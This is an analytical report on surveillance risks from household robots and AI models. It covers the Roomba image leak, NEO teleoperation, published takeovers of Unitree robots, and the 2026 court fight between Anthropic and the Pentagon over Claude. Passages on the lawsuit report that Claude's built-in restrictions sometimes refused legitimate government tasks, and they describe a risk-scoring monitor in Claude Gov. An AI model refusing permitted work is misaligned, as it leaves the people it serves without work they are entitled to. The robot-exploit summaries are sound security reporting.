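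Embodiment probably matters most for safeguards, because it changes who bears the loss. Ross Anderson's rule was that systems fail when one party guards them and another bears the loss. A robot's maker can expect a lawsuit if the robot breaks someone's arm, so it has a good reason to prevent the accident. When a stranger sees pictures of someone's bedroom, the harm is real but hard to price, much like the lost data that courts declined to compensate. Calo's reasoning therefore suggests that safeguards against injury will come sooner than safeguards against surveillance, although he does not draw that conclusion.

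He thinks lawyers should treat robotics as a separate subject but borrow from Internet law. One lesson is that a system's design can constrain people as effectively as a statute. For example, if a vacuum processes images without sending them anywhere, no contractor can leak them. Another is that courts reason by analogy. They have asked whether an email is more like a postcard or a sealed letter, and may have to decide whether someone watching through a robot is more like a visiting cleaner or a wiretapper.

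Calo also wants lawyers and engineers to work together. When drivers claimed that Toyota's software made cars accelerate unexpectedly, the Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA engineers to investigate. Calo has proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to keep such expertise in one place.

### Photographs from test vacuums

In 2020 iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, collected pictures from test models in the homes of volunteers and employees. It sent the pictures to companies including Scale AI, whose contractors labelled the objects in them to train software to recognise such objects. Contractors in Venezuela posted at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet, and others showed a child.

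The screenshots reached MIT Technology Review, which published its investigation in December 2022. iRobot confirmed that the pictures came from its test robots. Nearly a dozen testers then contacted the magazine, and half a dozen supplied copies of the agreements they had signed, which were similar. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the agreements allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection" but did not mention that people would look at the images.

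iRobot replied that no customer's data had leaked, because the pictures came from employees and paid data collectors who had consented. It ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. It did not say whether it would notify anyone else, although a blog post from IBM reports that iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale AI. The company's chief executive, Colin Angle, defended collecting such data as necessary for training its robots.

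One tester, who worked in a bank's IT department, thought that iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly, and pointed to a sticker about it on the robot. But he objected that a contractor had been able to export the pictures. Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that one person in a house had agreed on behalf of everyone who lived there. The agreement encouraged testers to keep children and anything else sensitive out of the robot's way, which is hard when the robot drives itself around the house several times a week.

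iRobot's process included giving the pictures to labellers, so better security against hackers would not have prevented the leak. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that a firm the foundation hired to test a different Roomba model in 2022 found no problems. The Army files that NBC reported on in 1975 raised the same difficulty as the leak, because encryption cannot protect people from an authorised recipient.

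### Remote operation

Makers of humanoid robots want far more pictures of homes than iRobot did, because their robots have many more chores to learn. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that these companies plan to train the robots partly in customers' homes, with people controlling them remotely.

The best-known example is NEO, which the company 1X put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X says that NEO works on its own by default and that an employee can guide it through unfamiliar chores. But DroneXL (2025), reporting on a Wall Street Journal reporter's test, said that at launch every task needed a remote operator. A session works roughly like this:

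1. The owner schedules a chore and approves the session.
2. An operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through NEO's cameras. A light on the robot's ear shows that someone is watching, according to Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy-compliance services.
3. The operator controls the robot's body to do the chore. 1X says that operators see people only as blurred shapes and must keep out of areas the owner has marked, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*.
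4. 1X can use the recording to teach NEO to do the chore alone.

These protections are so far the company's own claims, as Fortune (2025) noted. Blurring people does not hide a letter on a table, a box of pills or the layout of the house. If the robot does the blurring, clear pictures of people never leave the home, but if a server does it, the company can keep them. A human cleaner may see as much as a remote operator, but does not normally send their employer a video.

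Under remote control, NEO is close to a toy car with a camera, which Calo does not count as a robot because a person does the thinking. 1X has a strong financial reason to make NEO more independent. Live in the Future's *A $20,000 Home Robot Sold 10,000 Units in Five Days*, an unsigned blog post, estimates that operators for 10,000 robots would cost $109.5 million a year, or $30 a day for each robot. But to replace the operators, 1X will probably have to record much of what the operators see. Remote viewing would become permanent if 1X instead made remote labour its main business, as The Robot Report suggests, with workers miles away operating robots in homes, hotels and care facilities.

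It is unclear how many homes have a NEO. The blog's 10,000 "sales" were pre-orders, which required only a refundable $200 deposit. In August 2026, OODA Loop carried a report that 1X planned to deliver the robot by December, while Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, said the first deployments to consumers had started. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under the control of an operator wearing a headset.

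The legal terms put much of the burden on the buyer. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who orders a robot declares that they have read the privacy policy and consent to it, but the buyer's guests have not agreed to anything. A November 2025 copy of 1X's *Privacy Policy* lists rights that customers may have "depending on where you live", such as getting a copy of their data or having it deleted. A buyer in France can enforce these rights by law, but a buyer in an American state without a privacy statute may have to rely on the company's goodwill. Captain Compliance adds that the policy is generic and has no section on the robot's video.

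### Taking over a humanoid robot

Owners choose to give remote operators access, but researchers have shown that strangers could also take control of robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. Unitree's robots are relatively cheap, which makes them popular with both laboratories and security researchers.

In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre studied how owners connect Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted this exchange, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had found and published. Anyone within Bluetooth range could pose as the owner and send a command disguised as a Wi-Fi name or password, and the robot would run it with full privileges. The researchers published a harmless demonstration that restarted a robot, and warned that a real attacker could copy a robot's data or use it to infect other robots nearby.

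The researchers had told Unitree about the flaw in May, but the company stopped replying in July, so they published the flaw on 20 September, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Makris wondered whether the company was adding such flaws on purpose or was just careless, and called both possibilities "equally bad". The published evidence does not show which is true. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Unitree robot dog with the same flaw, but they ignored him.

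A spying claim from the same month has weaker support. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called Unitree's G1 humanoid a "trojan horse" that secretly sends sensor data to servers in China. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company. For ten minutes, the researchers captured the G1's messages before they were encrypted. Every five minutes the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes of data on its battery, the tilt and heading of its body, the torque and temperature of its joints, and the software it was running. It did so without notice to the owner, which may well breach European privacy law. But this is maintenance data, and the researchers did not confirm that the robot sent any sound or pictures.

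The researchers did find that the G1 had microphones, a camera and software that could stream video, and argued that someone could use these for spying. They also measured about one megabit per second on the main connection, which would come to almost 40 megabytes in five minutes. That is thousands of times more than the messages they described, and they do not explain the difference. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches, says that this data collection turns such robots into "mobile surveillance systems". The capture supports the weaker conclusion that the G1 has the parts for surveillance and a connection its owner does not control.

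Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a new way to take over the G1 in 2026, after about three months of work. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key. Unitree's servers then decrypted the key for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme combined this with errors in the robot's own software to gain complete control. He warned that an attacker could spy through the robot's camera and microphones, or switch off its collision detection, even though it weighs about 90 pounds. The attack could spread between robots, though he tested it on only two in the same room.

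Unitree handled this report much better. It paid Laflamme $5,000 and had added the ownership check by 6 August, less than three months after he discovered the problem. Errors inside the robot are harder to fix, however. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any released version of Unitree's software had corrected them.

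Such mistakes are more serious when different robots share software. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two humanoids and two robot dogs as affected by the 2025 flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree protected software updates. It appeared to affect every robot the company then sold, although nobody had publicly shown how to deliver a malicious update. Other makers have had trouble too. By February 2026, one man had accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums, according to a headline in Fortune.

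### Rules that apply before sale

Netscape could release its browser without first showing a regulator that the browser protected privacy. Robot makers already have to meet some requirements of this kind, and more will apply in Europe over the next year.

| Rule | Applies from | What makers or sellers must do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | January 2020 | Include reasonable security features, such as a unique password | Security |
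| UK product-security law | 29 April 2024 | Avoid shared default passwords, give a contact for reporting flaws, and say how long updates will last | Security |
| EU radio-equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Protect networks and personal data on devices that connect to the Internet | Security and some privacy |
| EU Data Act | 12 September 2025 | Tell buyers what data a product generates and where it is stored | Disclosure of data collection |
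| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Make controls safe, including against tampering that could cause an accident | Preventing injury |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and keep fixing them, normally for at least five years | Security |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest match for Unitree's problems. Since September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties will not apply to a robot sold before December 2027 unless its maker substantially changes it later.

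The Act also bears on surveillance by the maker, because it limits a product to the data it needs for its intended purpose. But the maker defines that purpose. A company that says its robot is meant to learn new chores can argue that it needs many hours of video from people's kitchens. The American Privacy Act has a similar weakness, because agencies draft their own lists of routine uses.

Britain's law is narrower. It bans shared passwords but does not treat cryptographic keys as passwords, so it probably would not have covered the keys in Unitree's robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances that other electrical rules cover, so it will matter more for factory and warehouse robots than for robot vacuums.

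The United States has no general federal security requirement for household robots. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024, but the company chosen to lead the scheme withdrew in December 2025. Kowatek's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, a repost of MIT Technology Review's first report, quotes an expert who considers the legal barriers to collecting consumer data fairly low. He explains that the Federal Trade Commission's powers are limited because deception is narrowly defined and the agency must prove harm to show that a practice is unfair.

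None of the security rules would have stopped iRobot from sending pictures to labellers. In Europe, such sharing falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits how a company may use the personal data it has collected.

### Whether existing law is enough

In 1996 Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the "law of cyberspace" made no more sense as a subject than a "law of the horse". Courts decide cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, but he thought lawyers learn more by studying the law of sales and injuries in general. Someone could make the same argument about robots today. European data-protection rules apply to a robot's camera without mentioning robots, and product-liability law has long covered machines that injure people. Rules written for one technology are also more likely to lock in early assumptions, as NIH's first recombinant DNA guidelines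 did.

General law has worked against home surveillance at least once, without special rules for cameras. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC accused it of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. But the FTC said that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in 2017, six years before the settlement.

Compensation is a clearer gap. The EU's revised product-liability law, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims for destroyed data, but not for a breach of privacy alone. Data-protection law does allow privacy claims, but it is mainly aimed at the organisations that use the data, which may not include the robot's maker. One of the newest laws on the subject therefore still treats injury and surveillance differently, a distinction that follows from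 Calo's argument.

Shaoshan Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the larger danger is slow governance. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, he describes three lags. Officials may be slow to see where robots are in use, institutions may be slow to act on that information, and help may be slow to reach the people affected.

Liu's evidence is mostly about jobs. He cites 295,045 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, or 54 per cent of world demand, but accepts that these were conventional machines and that there are few figures for more general robots. He describes his historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, as illustrations rather than predictions. He also concedes that some regulation already exists. Liu makes a reasonable case that governments lack good data on robots, but he does not establish that surveillance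 by robots is developing faster than the law.

His method of measuring delay is still useful. He counts from when a change becomes measurable until there is a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review, so a company's public statement does not count. By that standard, the Roomba case went badly, because about two years passed between the labelling project and the public report, and journalists discovered the leak. Unitree's improvement between 2025 and 2026 is better evidence for the other side, since researchers got a faster repair before most of the Cyber Resilience Act applied.

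Liu's first remedy is to make large operators report regularly where they use robots, which tasks the robots do and for how many hours. To protect companies and workers, he would restrict access to the reports and publish only combined figures. The reports would help fill the gap in workplace deployment data, but they would not show what the robots record. Governments could also ask whether a robot sends images off the premises, who can view them and how long the company keeps them. For household robots, they would have to ask the maker, because most families will not know the answers.

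## AI models and the dispute over domestic surveillance

Household robots add to the recordings that companies hold. Large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict and produce language, also change what people can do with existing records. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went to court after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

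### The cost of reading a million messages

Agencies collected more communications as the Internet grew, but they usually still needed analysts to work out what people meant. Computers could search for keywords and trace who had called whom, as the NSA did with Americans' telephone records. But a search for "bomb" would return film reviews and miss a plotter who wrote in code about a wedding cake. Agencies could therefore collect far more than they could read, which protected most of the people whose messages they held. Nobody had planned this limit, and no law preserved it. In 1968, the expense of matching government files had protected people in the same accidental way.

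A calculation shows roughly how much has changed. Suppose an agency has a million short messages and wants, for each one, a one-line summary, the names of everyone mentioned and the writer's attitude to some government policy.

| | Analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed work per message | 30 seconds | 600 tokens in, 100 tokens out |
| Assumed price | $60 an hour | $0.50 per million tokens in, $2 per million out |
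| Total time | 8,333 hours, or 4.6 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year | About 33 minutes, at two seconds a message and 1,000 messages at once |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $500 |

Companies price their models by the token, which is a fragment of a word. The figures are assumed round numbers, and an agency would pay more to run a model on classified computers. But even at ten times the price, a model would cost a hundredth of the analysts' wages for the same work.

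An AI model that screens messages would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million messages, an analyst who spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 false alarms would need about 333 hours to check them all. An agency that skips this check saves money, but the people it has misjudged bear the consequences.

Once a model turns each message into a list of names, places and dates, an ordinary database can match the list with other records, such as phone locations bought from data brokers. The result is close to the dossier that critics of the National Data Center feared in 1966, except that nobody has to organize the files first.

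AI models do not help an agency read properly encrypted messages, and they could reduce some intrusion. If software discards irrelevant messages, fewer officers read innocent people's private messages, though this benefit depends on what the agency sets the software to look for.

### What is known about agencies' use of AI

Privacy International, a London campaign group, published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* in November 2026. The paper concentrates on Britain, and its firmest evidence comes from officials. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in "a sea of data". In July 2025 the British government gave its national-security investment fund another £330 million over four years, some of which may go to AI. These facts show that the agencies use AI and intend to use more, but not whose data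 they analyse.

The study's more alarming claims are inferences. It concludes that agencies can "likely" analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. Privacy International acknowledges that it based this on leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements. All of it is technically plausible, since companies sell software for most of these tasks, but that is weak evidence of what any particular agency can do. The group also says it suspects that most agencies outside Britain work with few constraints.

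Evidence on immigration enforcement is a little more specific. Privacy International cites a March 2025 Reuters report on "Catch and Revoke", an American plan to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and help decide whose visas to cancel. In April 2025 ICE gave the data-analysis company Palantir a $30 million contract for software to help choose whom to arrest and to track who had left the country. Neither example shows how much officers rely on a model's judgment.

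Court records are better evidence of how the military uses AI models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic case. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and do some kinds of intelligence collection. The order does not describe what customers analysed.

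Foreign intelligence collected under Section 702 includes some Americans' messages. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that using language models on this data erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

The legal definition of a query gives some reason to agree. Section 702 defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications from the collected data. An FBI agent who types in the email address of a woman in Chicago is plainly making one. But the agent might instead ask an AI model to summarise all the correspondence of her cousin in Istanbul, a foreign target, and name anyone who seems to be helping him. The answer may describe the woman's messages in detail, although nobody searched for her. It is unclear whether this would count as a query about an American. If it doesn't, the FBI's published totals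 of such queries could keep falling while its agents learned more about Americans.

### From contract to blacklist

The Pentagon was at first satisfied with Anthropic. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

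In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin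 later remarked that the second threat would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute allowed him to give that order.

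Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, noted that no American company was known to have received such a designation under either law. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the company a hostile party. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

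Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In the San Francisco case, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

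### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national-security systems | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law that covers federal agencies generally |
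| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court's view of motive | The law requires some sign of hostility | A good motive makes no difference |
| Court's view of free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
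| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two to one |

Lin reasoned that Congress wrote Section 3252 out of concern about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. A supplier that openly refuses to sign a contract is not acting covertly. The Pentagon had also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But the company provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the end of the case, the government had largely abandoned its claim about back doors and was arguing instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic.

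Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, had a broader definition to apply. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. He gave less weight than Lin to the Pentagon's control over installed models, because the Pentagon would need newer versions and Anthropic would train those too.

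The refusals are weaker evidence than they first appear. The one case discussed in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the case shows that a model's built-in limits can get in the way of legitimate government work, even when nobody intends them to.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different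 threats.

The statutory rulings can both be right. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Michael's memo partly supports each court. It said the risk first rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which fits Katsas's account, and rose further as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits Lin's.

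For now, the second ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, while Lin's blocks the wider government ban on Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

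### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but Anthropic's leaders are not elected. Michael said that in December 2025 they had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Commanders would not want to wait for a company to answer such a call. Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. In the majority's view, balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

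The Pentagon also said the surveillance restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic replied that much of what worried it may be legal. It told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency could buy the locations of phones at a protest, collect the owners' public posts and have a model write a profile of each person. Federal agencies maintain that they need no warrant for the purchase, and anyone can read public posts. The Privacy Act restricts records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement.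 A contract that allows every lawful use therefore allows any surveillance that existing law fails to cover.

Anthropic also objected on technical grounds, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A supplier is well placed to judge that kind of risk because it knows how its model fails, but this knowledge gives it no advantage in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

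The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance but refused to rule it out in the contract. The refusal is good evidence that it wanted to keep its freedom of action. It had reasons to want that even without a plan to watch Americans, so the refusal is poor evidence of such a plan. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so under the clause officials could not always have been sure which searches the contract allowed. Accepting one supplier's limits might also have encouraged others to ask for their own.

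### What a contract can protect

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. After criticism, it added wording in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. In a leaked memo, Amodei, who had a competitor's interest in the matter, had dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The added wording does address purchased data, one of the largest gaps in existing law. But because it covers only intentional surveillance, it still leaves room for an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for someone else.

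MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the Pentagon was replacing Claude on its classified networks with other systems, including OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini. By June, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the move. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so Google presumably had to accept the lawful-use clause too.

Even a strict contract has weaknesses as a safeguard. Normally only the companies and agencies that signed it can enforce it, so the Americans it is supposed to protect usually cannot. Some of Anthropic's terms bound the Pentagon only indirectly, through the contractors whose platforms offered Claude. A supplier that sues the government for breach of contract can usually win money, but not an order to stop the breach. The supplier's main power is to withhold its next model, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that tries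 this has reason to fear a designation.

Breaches are also hard to detect. Lin found that the limits in Anthropic's terms were "purely contractual", because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company therefore has to ask others how Claude is used. In the one episode on record, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael counted the question against Anthropic in his memo, as part of the case for excluding it.

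Training a model to refuse would avoid some of these problems, because the refusal would work without anyone watching. But a model given a folder of messages may be unable to tell whether the writers are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. If it refuses too readily, it obstructs lawful investigations. The D.C. Circuit also treated built-in restrictions as part of the reason Claude was a risk, so this safeguard could now expose its maker to the same penalty.

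All these protections end when the customer changes supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. An AI company's restrictions cover only the use of its own models, just as a browser maker that blocked third-party cookies in 1997 would have protected only its own users.

### Exemptions and proposed laws

Legislation could bind every supplier and agency at once, but such laws often exempt national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. If police later use the same software to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. The exemption reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

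Other European law limits how agencies get their data. In 2020, in a case brought by Privacy International, the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy law applies when a government orders telephone and Internet companies to hand over data in bulk, even for national security. An agency may therefore have to justify to European judges how it obtained the data, even though the AI Act places no limits on the model it uses to analyse them.

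Britain has no general AI law. Privacy International complains that even when governments regulate AI, they still exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules, leaving the British agencies with "few guardrails". That description is too sweeping if it covers the collection of data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires both a minister and a judge to approve a warrant for bulk interception, and an independent commissioner inspects the agencies' work. The Act also limits the purposes for which officers may select intercepted messages to examine, though it is less clear how that limit applies when software summarises all the messages first. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for keeping large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A model can build a detailed account of someone's life from thousands of public posts that may each reveal little.

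In the United States, the main proposals each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant rule for Section 702 searches | Require a court order to read an American's messages found by a search | Summaries that a model produces without a search for any American |
| Limits on buying personal data | Stop agencies from buying what they would need a court's permission to demand | Public posts, and data that agencies already hold |
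| AI Guardrails Act, introduced by Senator Elissa Slotkin in March 2026 | Bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance | Civilian agencies such as the FBI and ICE |

Slotkin's bill is the closest to what Anthropic wanted, and would give the limit the democratic authority that a company's terms lack. It would still need a workable definition of mass surveillance, and someone with access to the Pentagon's systems to check compliance. Congress could act sooner when it decides whether to renew Section 702, by extending the definition of a query to cover any use of software that produces information about an identifiable American, whether or not an agent typed in that person's name.

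## What historians and governance scholars conclude for AI, and how far the comparison holds

Most scholars who compare AI with older technologies want governments to act sooner than they did with the Internet. They disagree about how, and the historical record supports some of their proposals much better than others.

### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict the harm correctly.

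Legislators can, for example, set a short retention period for number-plate camera records without knowing who will misuse them or how. Suppose a network photographs a million cars a day. If police keep each record for 30 days, which was Flock's default until August 2026, the database always holds 30 million records, and a corrupt officer or a hacker can search them all. With a seven-day limit it holds seven million, and under New Hampshire's three-minute rule it holds about 2,000, plus any matches.

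This partly answers Croy's objection that nobody can budget for an error they cannot foresee, since deleting records early costs little money. But police then lose the chance to trace a murderer's car after the crime, and deletion comes too late once somebody has read the data. Following Collingridge's advice on surveillance therefore means preferring limits on collection and storage to powers to investigate afterwards.

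An agency could apply the same advice to AI by signing short contracts and keeping more than one supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude, which shows that a customer can change models within months. But switching also let the Pentagon escape a supplier's limits on surveillance, so flexibility can make safeguards easier to remove.

### Who should oversee a new technology

Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from the histories of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and police forensics that researchers' self-policing is not enough, that oversight must include people outside research, and that reviews must be repeated as the technology and its uses change. They reason that scientists are bad at predicting what the public and officials will do with an invention. For example, the physicists who campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy did not foresee that officials would use secrecy against them.

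The spread of web encryption is a partial exception to the first principle, because engineers and companies achieved it without a law. But encryption cost powerful businesses little. The 1997 rule against third-party cookies would have cost them more, and the main browser makers ignored it. Self-policing seems to fail mainly when a safeguard is expensive for those who would have to adopt it.

Medical research is one of their examples of outside oversight. In 1974, after revelations about the Tuskegee study of syphilis in Black men in Alabama, Congress passed the National Research Act. Federally funded research on people must now go before a local review board with at least one member who represents nonscientific concerns, and participants must give informed consent. But these rules work poorly when researchers get their data from an outside company. Few of the people whose photographs and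 records were used to train AI systems agreed to it.

Outsiders do not always want more privacy. Congress, an outside overseer, required telephone companies in 1994 to build in access for wiretaps. The hearings in Cambridge worked differently because the residents lived near the laboratory and would have suffered from an accident. Oversight of surveillance probably also needs seats for the people at risk, meaning those whom the agencies are likely to watch.

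The case for recurring reviews is stronger, as NIH's slow revision of its first recombinant DNA guidelines shows. But a scheduled review can achieve little when the evidence is secret, as it was when Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012.

David Clark, who helped lead the work on the Internet's protocols, doubts that engineers have much power over what happens to their inventions. In *The Technologists are Not in Control* (Klym, 2021), he recalls designing a way to give urgent packets priority so that Internet calls would sound better. An executive at an Internet provider asked why he should pay for it "so that Bill Gates can make money selling Internet telephony". Providers that sold ordinary telephone service had no reason to help a competitor. Clark had thought of the feature as a technical improvement, but because it also affected who made money, the companies decided whether to use it.

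Clark does not believe he could have built a network that was open to every use and still prevented bad behaviour by applications. He is right about advertising, since no packet format can stop a website from sharing the data it holds about a reader. But his view is less convincing for interception, because the designers could have published an optional encryption standard once public-key methods existed.

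He favours rules that bind a whole industry, because a company that behaves well on its own will lose to its rivals. The Pentagon dispute closely fits this argument, since Anthropic kept its restrictions and OpenAI announced a deal within hours.

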